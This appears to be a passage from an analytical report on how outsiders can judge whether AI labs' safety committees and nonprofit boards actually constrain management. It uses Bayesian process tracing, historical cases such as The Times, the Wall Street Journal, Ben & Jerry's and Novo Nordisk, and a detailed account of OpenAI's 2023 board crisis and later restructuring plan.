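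Realist evaluation therefore gives an outsider a basis for judging whether good conduct in easy years would continue in hard ones. If the evidence suggests that managers defer to a trust because they have had to give up little by doing so, their past deference is weak evidence that they would defer in a crisis. But an outsider who studies one company sees few combinations of circumstances, and someone who wants to defend the trust can always blame a failure on unusual circumstances.

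### Are the probabilities just invented?

The most obvious objection to the Bayesian form is that nobody has measured how often ineffective committees refuse plans. Fairfield and Charman accept that numbers may only give vague judgments a false precision. They also admit that the method is laborious. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform, with six pieces of evidence, is longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concludes that the method currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, dispute Zaks's account of the method and defend its value for qualitative research.

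This method can easily produce false confidence. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that the committee matters, then finds five clues, each twice as probable if it matters as if it doesn't. Multiplying the ratios gives 32 and raises the probability to 0.93. But if all five clues are news stories based on the same company briefing, they amount to one, and the probability should be only 0.46. Fairfield and Charman guard against this error by judging each new piece of evidence in light of what the observer already knows. In the Chilean case, they counted statements by the former president and a finance ministry official as one piece of evidence, because the two had probably discussed the matter and shared an analysis. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a lab's sources overlap in this way.

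The best reply is that researchers have to make these judgments anyway, and Bayesian analysis makes them transparent. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, attributes this point to the political scientist Macartan Humphreys. Someone who concludes from the minutes that the committee is effective has assumed that ineffective committees seldom produce such minutes, whether or not they put a number on that assumption. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can also report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting probabilities.

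This reply justifies using numbers to locate a disagreement, but it does not make the final figure trustworthy. If two observers discover that one assumes 0.02 and the other 0.10, they know they should investigate staged refusals, but neither should tell the public that the committee is 87% likely to be effective.

### Evidence from interested parties

Almost everything outsiders know about a lab's internal decisions comes from someone with a stake in how those decisions look. Fairfield and Charman advise defining the evidence as "source S stated X", never simply as X. Under this rule, the evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice formally requested a delay is that its chair reported the requests under oath, in a lawsuit against the company. The oath makes it unlikely that the chair invented the requests. But the chair could truthfully give the same testimony if the committee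 were ineffective and neither request had changed a release date.

Selective publication can make even an accurate document weaker evidence. The calculation above assumed that nobody had picked the meeting for what its minutes contained. Suppose the committee has met twenty times and the company publishes the minutes that make it look strongest. If each meeting of an ineffective committee independently has a 2% chance of producing a recorded refusal, the chance of at least one in twenty meetings is 33%. For an effective committee, it is over 99%. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 15 to 3, and the same published minutes raise the observer's probability to 0.56 rather than 0.87.

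Critics can also release documents selectively. A former employee might release the one memo, out of many, in which managers ignored the committee. Selection is much less of a problem when neither side chose the documents, as when a court orders a company to produce a complete series.

### Explanations fitted afterwards

Once an outcome is known, people can usually make it fit what they already believed. If a committee blocks a release, its supporters say it works. If the committee approves the release, they say it was satisfied, and if it never meets, they say managers have learned to anticipate its views. Van Evera says evidence cannot test a theory that is consistent with every possible observation. Anticipation of a committee's views is a real form of influence, but it is a particularly easy explanation to abuse in this way.

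Bayes' rule, applied honestly, penalises a hypothesis that can accommodate any outcome, because the probabilities it gives to all the possible outcomes must add up to one. Suppose a committee could refuse a release, delay it, attach conditions or approve it outright. A supporter of the committee who finds these equally likely gives each a probability of 25%. Someone who thinks the committee is passive might give outright approval 85%. If the committee then approves the release outright, the supporter can still explain it, but an observer who had given the supporter's view a probability of 30% and the passive view 70% should lower the supporter's to 11%. Fairfield and Charman (2022), in *Iterative Research*, call the terms that impose this kind of penalty Occam factors.

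A revised explanation also needs new evidence. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for evaluators, says that the more an investigator changes a hypothesis to fit awkward facts, the more important it is to derive new predictions from it and test them. If supporters of a committee that never meets now argue that managers change their plans because they expect it to object, they should be able to say which plans were dropped or changed, and what record of this might exist.

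Researchers disagree more about whether investigators should write down their predictions beforehand. In *A Dialogue with the Data* (2019), Fairfield and Charman argue that researchers do not need special procedures to separate exploring a case from testing explanations of it. Their logic is sound, since the probability of a piece of evidence under a hypothesis does not depend on when someone thought of the hypothesis. But people estimate these probabilities badly once they know what happened, and many of those who judge AI labs work for them, invest in them or campaign against them. Writing predictions in advance helps protect against the observer's bias.

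A useful prediction states the event, the deadline, how to settle what happened, and a probability under each hypothesis. An observer might write that a rival will probably release a comparable model before a certain lab has finished its safety tests. The observer might then give a 0.7 probability that the lab will finish the tests before releasing its own model if its committee constrains it, and 0.3 if the committee does not. If the observer's initial confidence that the committee constrains the lab was 0.3, it would rise to 0.5 if the lab finished the tests before release and fall to 0.16 if it did not. Recording these probabilities in advance prevents the observer from counting finished tests as strong evidence for the committee but dismissing an early release as irrelevant.

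Companies can read published predictions and stage the evidence they describe. If observers announce that a single recorded refusal would impress them, managers can submit a plan they never wanted so that the committee will refuse it. Waiting while a competitor takes customers is much harder to fake, although observers would still have to find out whether the committee caused the delay.

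## How have similar mechanisms fared in other companies?

The examples above used an invented starting probability of 0.3. The record of older companies provides a less arbitrary one. Several have had bodies meant to protect something other than profit, and some of those bodies have faced an owner who wanted to override them.

### The independent directors of The Times

When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981, he already owned two popular British papers, The Sun and the News of the World. The House of Lords Select Committee on Communications' *First Report* recounts that he agreed to strengthen a group of outside directors so that the government would not refer the purchase to the competition authority. That authority had dismissed a weaker version of this arrangement as "window-dressing" in 1966, when Lord Thomson bought the papers. The report attributes the editors'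 freedom under Thomson to his own restraint, not to the outside directors.

The undertakings that Times Newspapers (1981) published gave the independent directors considerable new formal powers. The company needed a majority of them to agree before it could appoint or remove an editor or sell either paper, and they could also arbitrate disputes. The editors were to control their papers' political policy, and the board was to consult them before setting an annual editorial budget.

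These protections were tested within a year. Harold Evans, then the new editor of The Times, described what happened decades later at the Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into the British press (*Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012*, 2012). Evans testified that Murdoch pressed him to support the government's economic policy and gave instructions to his staff behind his back, and that managers never produced the promised budget. Managers also moved ownership of both titles to another Murdoch company, at a board meeting that only two of nine directors attended. The independent directors were furious and forced Murdoch to reverse the transfer. When Murdoch asked them to approve Evans's resignation, they replied that he would have to ask Evans.

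Evans resigned anyway in March 1982. Four of the independent directors backed him, but he was demoralised and did not want to endure any more harassment. The directors' power to block an editor's dismissal could not keep Murdoch from making the job intolerable.

The trade secretary, John Biffen, told Parliament that Evans could have taken his case to the independent directors but chose not to (Hansard, 1982). Evans testified that he had asked several of them for help. In 2011, the directors then in office wrote that no editor had ever used the formal right of appeal. All of these statements can be true if Evans sought help only informally. Evans had obvious reasons to blame Murdoch, but his word is not the only evidence about the titles, because an MP also mentioned the reversal in the same exchange with Biffen.

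In *Witness Statement* (2011), the directors Bagnall, Eccles and colleagues also claimed a kind of influence that leaves few traces. They compared their presence to a nuclear weapon, saying it deterred the proprietor from interfering. As evidence, they noted that both papers had reported freely on phone hacking at the News of the World. This is weak evidence, because ignoring a scandal that every rival was covering would have embarrassed the papers. The directors also conceded that a proprietor was unlikely to nominate an editor with very different views, and could remove one by means other than dismissal.

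James Harding, the editor of The Times, left in December 2012 after learning that Murdoch wanted someone else. Press Gazette reported that the independent directors declined to approve permanent editors for The Times and The Sunday Times because they were concerned about the undertakings, which included keeping the papers separate. The company installed its choices as acting editors, so they ran the papers while the directors withheld approval. InPublishing's *Times and Sunday Times Editors confirmed* reports that the directors approved both men later in 2013, after obtaining written assurances that the papers would stay separate.

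The government loosened the undertakings in 2019 so that the papers could share journalists, and released the company from them in February 2022 (DCMS, *Media Update*, 2022). The independent directors did not resist. Likierman's *Letters from Editors and INDs* gives their view that the undertakings were no longer relevant and that editors' contracts would protect independence better. *Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch's legal undertakings end* (Tobitt, 2022) reports 17 resignations from the board in the month after the release. Still, the arrangement lasted 41 years, probably in part because Murdoch could not abolish it without the government's consent.

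### The Wall Street Journal's special committee

Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in 2007. This time the protection was a five-member committee with its own contract. Hiring or removing any of three senior editors required the committee's approval, and it could go to court to enforce its decisions, according to Article & Journal Resources' *Meet the Editorial Committee* (2007). News Corporation's *Agreement* with the committee also covers members' expenses, their access to information and the arbitration of disputes.

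Marcus Brauchli, the Journal's managing editor, resigned on April 22, 2008. The committee learned of this only afterward and complained that this met neither the letter nor the spirit of the agreement (Talking Biz News). But its members saw no practical way to "unresign" him, as their report put it (quoted in Poynter, 2011). According to Columbia Journalism Review, the agreement did not explicitly cover an editor who resigned voluntarily, for money, after the owner had hollowed out his job. The same magazine had argued in *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed* (2008) that the committee's powers extended to changes in an editor's duties and authority. If that is right, the members had grounds to act before Brauchli left.

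The committee then approved Robert Thomson, who had been involved in Brauchli's departure, as the next editor. WARC reported that the committee called the process unacceptable, found that editorial integrity had not been at issue, and received an apology from the Journal's publisher.

Brauchli's exit, like Evans's under the same owner 26 years earlier, showed that an owner can get around a veto over dismissal by making an editor willing to resign. Similarly, a lab that needed its safety committee's approval to fire the head of safety could cut that person's staff and computing power, then offer them a generous settlement to resign.

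The public learned how Brauchli left because the committee published a chronology and the Journal reported on it. Otherwise, outsiders would have known little more than that an editor had resigned and the committee had approved his successor, and the mechanism would have appeared to be working normally. The committee still exists, and Business Wire reported in 2026 that it must approve the appointment of the Journal's two top editors.

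### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 under a merger agreement that created an independent board to protect the brand's integrity and social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the brand rights there to an Israeli businessman, and Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever to block the deal. The two sides settled in December 2022, and the ice cream remained on sale in the West Bank.

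A second lawsuit began in 2024. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) describes the board's allegations that Unilever had forced out the brand's chief executive and blocked political statements, and Unilever's position that its contractual rights allowed its actions. In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and the new parent changed the rules on who could sit on the independent board. Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reported that Magnum removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and set term limits that would force out two other directors. Three more would lose their seats unless they completed training, accepted new terms and signed what the board called an "allegiance pledge" by December 23.

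The independent directors then tried to appoint a former employee as a director and accused Magnum of blocking the choice, according to Look's *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment of New Director*. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had gone. The two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum says that the departed directors had become ineligible and that its contracts permitted the changes, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026).

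In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. The former directors could still win something on the remaining claims, but they had already been off the board for about seven months. A right to sue protects much less if the parent can replace the people who hold it faster than a court can rule. The lawsuits did produce evidence, since most of what outsiders know about this dispute comes from court filings, in which each side had a reason to contradict the other's account.

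### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

A foundation controls a majority of the shareholders' votes at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. In October 2025, the foundation and the company's board disagreed over who should sit on the board. The directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise maintain continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) quoted the company's announcement, which gave the foundation's majority of the votes as one of the board's reasons for calling a special shareholders' meeting.

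Seven directors, including the chair, gave up their seats. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced the result of the meeting on November 14, 24 days after the dispute became public. The new chair was the Foundation's candidate, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company.

The evidence that the Foundation caused this change is unusually good. The outgoing directors had said they preferred a different outcome, and they named the Foundation's votes as a reason for giving way. Outsiders could see the change at once because listed companies have to announce changes of directors. This is also an example of anticipated reaction, since the directors left before anyone had voted against them.

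The quarrel was over the makeup of the board, and the Foundation's wealth depends heavily on the company's success, so the dispute did not test whether the Foundation would give up money for a public purpose. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* quoted Sørensen telling investors that this was not the kind of governance the Foundation wanted for the future. Even an owner with the votes to replace a board may be reluctant to do so, and a lab's trustees, who do not own the company, might be even more reluctant.

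### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what users may post. The board began work in 2020. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the board's rulings on individual posts bind the company but its wider recommendations do not. Meta has upheld the rulings, according to Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*, which summarises the board's own five-year report.

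The published figures for Meta's action on Oversight Board recommendations are high, but they include recommendations that Meta has not fully implemented. The board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says that Meta had implemented, was making progress on, or reported already doing 74% of them. The board's full *2024 Annual Report* (2025) adds that the board requires Meta to prove that it has implemented a recommendation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that by the end of 2025 the company had committed to implement, or to explore the feasibility of implementing, 80% of 326 recommendations.

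Neither percentage measures how often the board changed what Meta did. A recommendation makes no difference if Meta was already doing what it asked. Progress can also be slow. In an appendix covering the second half of 2025, Meta listed 89 recommendations, with 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and 2 with no further updates. The appendix may leave out recommendations that Meta finished earlier, so the 24% listed as complete is not a lifetime rate. But it suggests that the larger figures depend heavily on counting recommendations that are still in progress.

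In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its independent fact-checking program in the United States, and it relaxed its rules on hateful speech. These were among the largest changes to Meta's content policies since its Oversight Board began work, and the board had no power to stop them. That April, the board criticised Meta for making the announcement hastily and urged it to assess the effects on human rights. The percentage of recommendations that Meta followed does not reflect this episode, because it includes only questions on which the board had made a recommendation.

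### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more independence, with proposals that included a partial spinout and a nonprofit-style legal structure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

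The sellers of Dow Jones and Ben & Jerry's asked for protections before the sale closed, when they could still refuse to sell. DeepMind's managers asked after their parent company already owned DeepMind. They could threaten to resign, but that was evidently not enough to secure the protections they wanted.

No legal barrier protected DeepMind's autonomy, so it depended on custom and on its leaders' standing. In August 2026, co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped aside as its head, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that his successor would answer to Google's chief executive. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported that several engineers feared the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its research autonomy. Unlike Dow Jones, DeepMind has no body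 with a duty to publish an account of what happened, so outsiders have only the concerns of anonymous engineers and a Google spokesperson's denial.

### Companies owned by foundations

Individual disputes are a poor guide to how a governance structure performs in ordinary years. Economists have studied performance in such years for industrial foundations, which are self-governing nonprofits, such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, that own businesses.

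*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations performed slightly better than those with private owners or dispersed shareholders. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared how far ahead companies seemed to plan under foundation ownership and other kinds of ownership. Its working version reported that foundation-owned companies survived longer, carried less debt, replaced their managers less often and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior.

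German evidence is less favorable. Draheim and Franke (2017) matched foundation-owned companies with similar family firms and found that the foundation-owned companies performed slightly worse financially, were financed more cautiously and were more labor-intensive. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviewed research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States. It concluded that the model is financially sustainable but needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

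These studies weaken one objection to the labs' mechanisms, that a company cannot compete if its controlling body does not exist to make shareholders rich. They do not show that foundations help companies survive, because founders may be more likely to leave a business to a foundation if it is already sound. Replacing managers less often could reflect patience or lax supervision. The results also do not show how often a foundation made its company turn down profitable business for the public's sake.

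### Which features mattered?

| Body | Who chose its members | Ability to sue | Money and information | Power over managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times directors | The directors, subject to a company veto | Government held the undertakings | Company paid them; its managers withheld figures | Could block an editor's dismissal |
| Dow Jones committee | Settled as part of the 2007 sale | Yes | Contract covered both; members still learned late | Could block an editor's removal |
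| Ben & Jerry's board | The board, until the parent changed the rules | Yes, and it did | Parent controlled the finances | None over the parent's managers |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | The Foundation | Did not need to | Its own | Could replace the board |
| Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs | No | Depends on Meta for both | None |

Only the body that could replace the company's directors clearly got its way in its main conflict. Having its own money probably helped, but the outgoing directors mentioned its votes, not its money.

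Having independent-minded members was not enough to make these mechanisms work. Several of the Times directors supported Evans vehemently, and the Ben & Jerry's directors fought their parent company in court. The Times directors won when Murdoch needed something only they could give, such as consent to move the titles, and lost when he could get what he wanted without asking them. An outsider assessing a lab's committee should therefore ask what managers could do without its consent to get nearly the same result as an action it can forbid.

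Appointment rules mattered most at Ben & Jerry's, where Magnum rewrote the conditions of membership for people who already held seats. The Times company could also reject a nominee, but Bagnall and colleagues explained that if the two sides couldn't agree on one within four months, the directors' nominee joined automatically. A lab's founding documents may thoroughly protect a body's powers but still let the company decide who is eligible to use them.

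### What base rate do the cases support?

Excluding DeepMind, which never got a mechanism, four of these bodies lacked the power to replace the company's directors. Each failed to prevent the outcome in its most serious conflict, if Meta's policy changes count as a conflict. The formula used to bound a mechanism's failure rate after a run of passes can also bound the success rate after a run of failures. With four failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 53%. These cases are therefore consistent with a success rate of about half, even before any correction for how they came to light.

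The public record could greatly understate how often these mechanisms work, because an owner who drops a plan that the independent directors would oppose has no reason to announce it, while an editor who resigns in anger may write a book about it. Sometimes nobody checks whether a mechanism worked. In 1994, the British government let a newspaper group buy the Nottingham Evening Post on condition that it set up a board to protect editorial independence. The Select Committee on Communications could not find out whether this had worked, because the competition authorities did not monitor companies after a merger.

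Suppose that 80% of failures become public but only 10% of successes do. If such bodies succeed half the time, one publicised case in nine will be a success, and the chance that four publicised cases are all failures is 62%. If they succeed only 20% of the time, the chance is 88%. That is only about 1.4 times as high, so the four failures barely distinguish the two success rates. They are better evidence against a success rate of 80%, which would make the chance only 20%. These reporting rates are guesses, but they show that the cases can rule out a high success rate much more easily than they can establish a low one.

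The bodies also did different work from a lab's overseers. The Times directors knew what it meant for Murdoch to replace an editor, and they did not have to interpret technical tests or estimate the chance of a disaster. Overseers who are unsure whether a model is dangerous may defer to managers more readily than these directors did. But a possible catastrophe is a better reason for a public fight than an editor's job, and governments might support overseers who raised the alarm. These cases don't show which effect is larger.

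If a body can only refuse certain decisions, around one in four seems a reasonable starting estimate of its chance of success on a matter its company cares about intensely, though the same record could support 10% or 40%. The only case here of a body with the power to replace directors is at Novo Nordisk, and it involved a commercial dispute and an owner with most of the votes. It shows that this power can work within weeks, but not how often people use it to put the public ahead of profit. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which could fire the company's chief executive, is a closer comparison for an AI lab.

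## What did the 2023 OpenAI board crisis and its aftermath show?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal power over its company as the Novo Nordisk Foundation has over Novo Nordisk. It was the board of a nonprofit that had set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money but still governed everything OpenAI did. Most of the directors were independent, and OpenAI (2023) stated that these directors held no equity. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity, and it had no duty to earn investors a return. Microsoft, which invested $10 billion that year (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), had no seat on the board, and no investor could vote the directors out.

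### Five days in November

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors fired Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman quit in protest, and Murati soon moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023).

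McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Late on Sunday, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

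The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

On Tuesday night, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal.

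### Three readings and their tests

Observers could conclude that the mechanism failed, because the directors could not enforce their decision. They could also conclude that it partly worked, because a nonprofit board fired the head of a very valuable company without asking its investors. Or they could conclude that the crisis hardly tested the mechanism, because the dispute was more about candor and trust than about a safety decision. The table uses hoop tests, which an explanation must pass to survive, and smoking-gun tests, which strongly support an explanation that passes.

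| Reading | What the reading predicts | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board could not hold its decision | Directors gave way while still thinking the removal justified | Hoop | Probably passed |
| The board could not hold its decision | Someone who wanted Altman gone backed his return for fear of collapse | Smoking gun | Passed |
| The mechanism worked in part | The removal took legal effect without investors' consent | Hoop | Passed |
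| The mechanism worked in part | OpenAI later made a safer decision because of the crisis | Smoking gun | No public evidence |
| The crisis hardly tested the mechanism | No particular safety decision prompted the removal | Hoop | Passed |
| The crisis hardly tested the mechanism | The directors' complaints had nothing to do with safety oversight | Hoop | Failed |

These results rest mainly on the WilmerHale review and on testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*, and both need some discounting.

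The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review, not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers had chosen the firm, according to OpenAI (2023). Both had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to be removed would have restarted a crisis in which the company nearly lost most of its staff. The review's conclusion that his conduct "did not mandate removal" is therefore weak evidence in his favor. The conclusion is also modest, since a board may have good reason to fire a chief executive without being obliged to.

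WilmerHale concluded that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement accurately gave their reasons. These findings in the old board's favor are more informative than the others because they were less convenient for the new board.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced evidence that the company had not chosen to release. Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competing lab, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. After a three-week trial in 2026, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders cannot use the verdict to judge whether Altman misled his board and have to weigh the testimony themselves.

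### Why the directors gave way

Sutskever's testimony is especially useful because he supported both Altman's removal and his reinstatement. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that he had thought they should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

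At the trial, Sutskever said he later backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). If he had changed his mind about Altman, saying so would have been more comfortable for someone who still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers.

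Two others gave similar explanations. According to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and told different people different things, but that she supported his return because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the staff letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

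These accounts are not fully independent, because all three witnesses may have relied on the executives' warnings that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. But that forecast could explain why people acted as they did even if it was wrong. The testimony also shows that the number of signatures is a poor measure of what employees thought of the board's complaint. Some signed out of loyalty to Altman, some probably wanted to sell their shares, and at least a few shared the directors' doubts about him.

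The directors could dismiss any employee but could not stop employees from leaving. Microsoft was ready to hire all of them, so they could have moved most of what made OpenAI valuable to a company the nonprofit did not control. The board would have kept its full legal authority over an organization with few people left. Sutskever recalled the executives telling the board that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replying that it would be consistent. He also described a brief discussion that weekend of a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. By his account, the other directors were much more open to this than he was, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the idea went no further. If his memory is accurate, at least one director was prepared to put the mission ahead of the company's survival. That would make the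 board's retreat stronger evidence of its weakness than if the directors had cared only about keeping OpenAI intact.

A rival explanation is that these particular directors handled the removal badly. WilmerHale found that they acted quickly, without telling important stakeholders in advance, fully investigating or letting Altman respond. It also found that they did not expect to destabilize the company. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. A better-prepared board might have confirmed the allegations, found a successor who supported the removal, and given the staff specific reasons for it.

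The board's defeat is much weaker evidence that it lacked power over management if poor preparation explains much of the loss. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that OpenAI's board could or could not usually prevail over management in a serious dispute. The observer thinks a board that could usually prevail would still lose 40% of fights as badly prepared as this one, while a board that could not would lose 90%. The defeat then lowers the probability that the board could usually prevail from 50% to 31%. If the observer instead thinks preparation matters little, and that the stronger board would lose only 10% of such fights, the probability falls to 10%. These percentages are invented, and the testimony doesn't show which estimate is closer, because nobody saw a well-prepared board try.

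### How much did the dispute have to do with safety?

WilmerHale found that Altman's removal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development, and the former directors did not claim otherwise. In testimony quoted by Ortutay and O'Brien, Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight. Stopping a dangerous release would have made the former directors look better, so their never claiming to have done so is strong evidence that there was no such release. The firing was therefore at most a weak live test.

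But some of the directors' and executives' complaints were about information that a safety overseer needs. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided that a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*; Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo contains a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, but he got it from Murati and never asked the lawyer involved, so the memo and her testimony count as one source. Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Murati now runs a competing AI company, though she was under oath and her account fits what she told Sutskever in 2023. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

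McCauley testified that Altman did not tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Anyone who claims that the nonprofit board restrained OpenAI's releases has to show that the directors knew about them in advance, and on McCauley's account they did not know about the company's most important release. Her account does not show whether Altman expected the board to have no objection or wanted to avoid one.

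A board that cannot trust what its chief executive says about safety reviews cannot judge whether a release is safe, even if every release so far has been harmless. McCauley testified that the nonprofit's structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to doubt whether they could believe what Altman told them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the court that a nonprofit board should not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a required safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume their version of the facts, so his opinion supports this standard but is not evidence that Altman violated it.

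The outcome of the crisis is still useful evidence for outsiders, even though a dispute that did not begin over the safety of a model hardly tested the mechanism. The directors were trying to restore their ability to oversee the company, and they lost to employees and an investor who could leave it. The same people could have put the same pressure on a board that had blocked a model. A clear warning of danger might have won over some of the staff, which the vague complaint about candor failed to do, but it might also have cost the company more money and made the investors angrier.

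### What the removal achieved

The board had the legal power to remove the CEO. The removal took effect immediately, no investor had to approve it, and even the lawyers the new board hired agreed that it was within the old board's discretion. The Times directors never had this kind of power over Rupert Murdoch.

For a long time, though, the board could not in practice use its power to remove Altman. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened only after several directors had left for unrelated reasons. An outsider who read OpenAI's governing documents in 2022 would have found the same legal power over the chief executive as in November 2023, but could not have known that one of the directors thought using it was not feasible.

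The crisis also led to some reforms. When the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees. It probably would not have adopted them together at that time without Altman's firing. It is not publicly known whether any of them changed a later safety decision.

However, three of the four directors who voted for the removal lost their seats. Campbell testified that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". By the end of 2024, OpenAI had also disbanded two teams that worked on long-term risks, including hers. It might have done so under the old board too, since Campbell described a gradual shift from research towards commercial products over her years there. But later directors know what happened to those who tried to fire Altman, which probably makes another attempt less likely.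 Altman may be more careful with directors now that he knows a board can dismiss him without warning, but there is no public evidence that he is.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

The next serious test came in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and use its wealth for charitable work. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that proposals of this kind would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little meaningful control.

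OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares, and the commercial pressure was real. In early 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The directors therefore had to choose between keeping the nonprofit in charge as a governance mechanism and securing money that OpenAI might otherwise lose.

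Musk and others opposed the plan. Musk was already suing, and in February 2025 he led an unsolicited offer of about $97 billion for control of OpenAI. The board rejected the offer, but it still made the plan harder to carry out, because a charity that gives up control of a business must get fair value for it, and there was now a large public bid to compare with. Former employees, academics and nonprofit groups asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. One coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has more than 50 member organizations, according to Bracy, who belongs to it.

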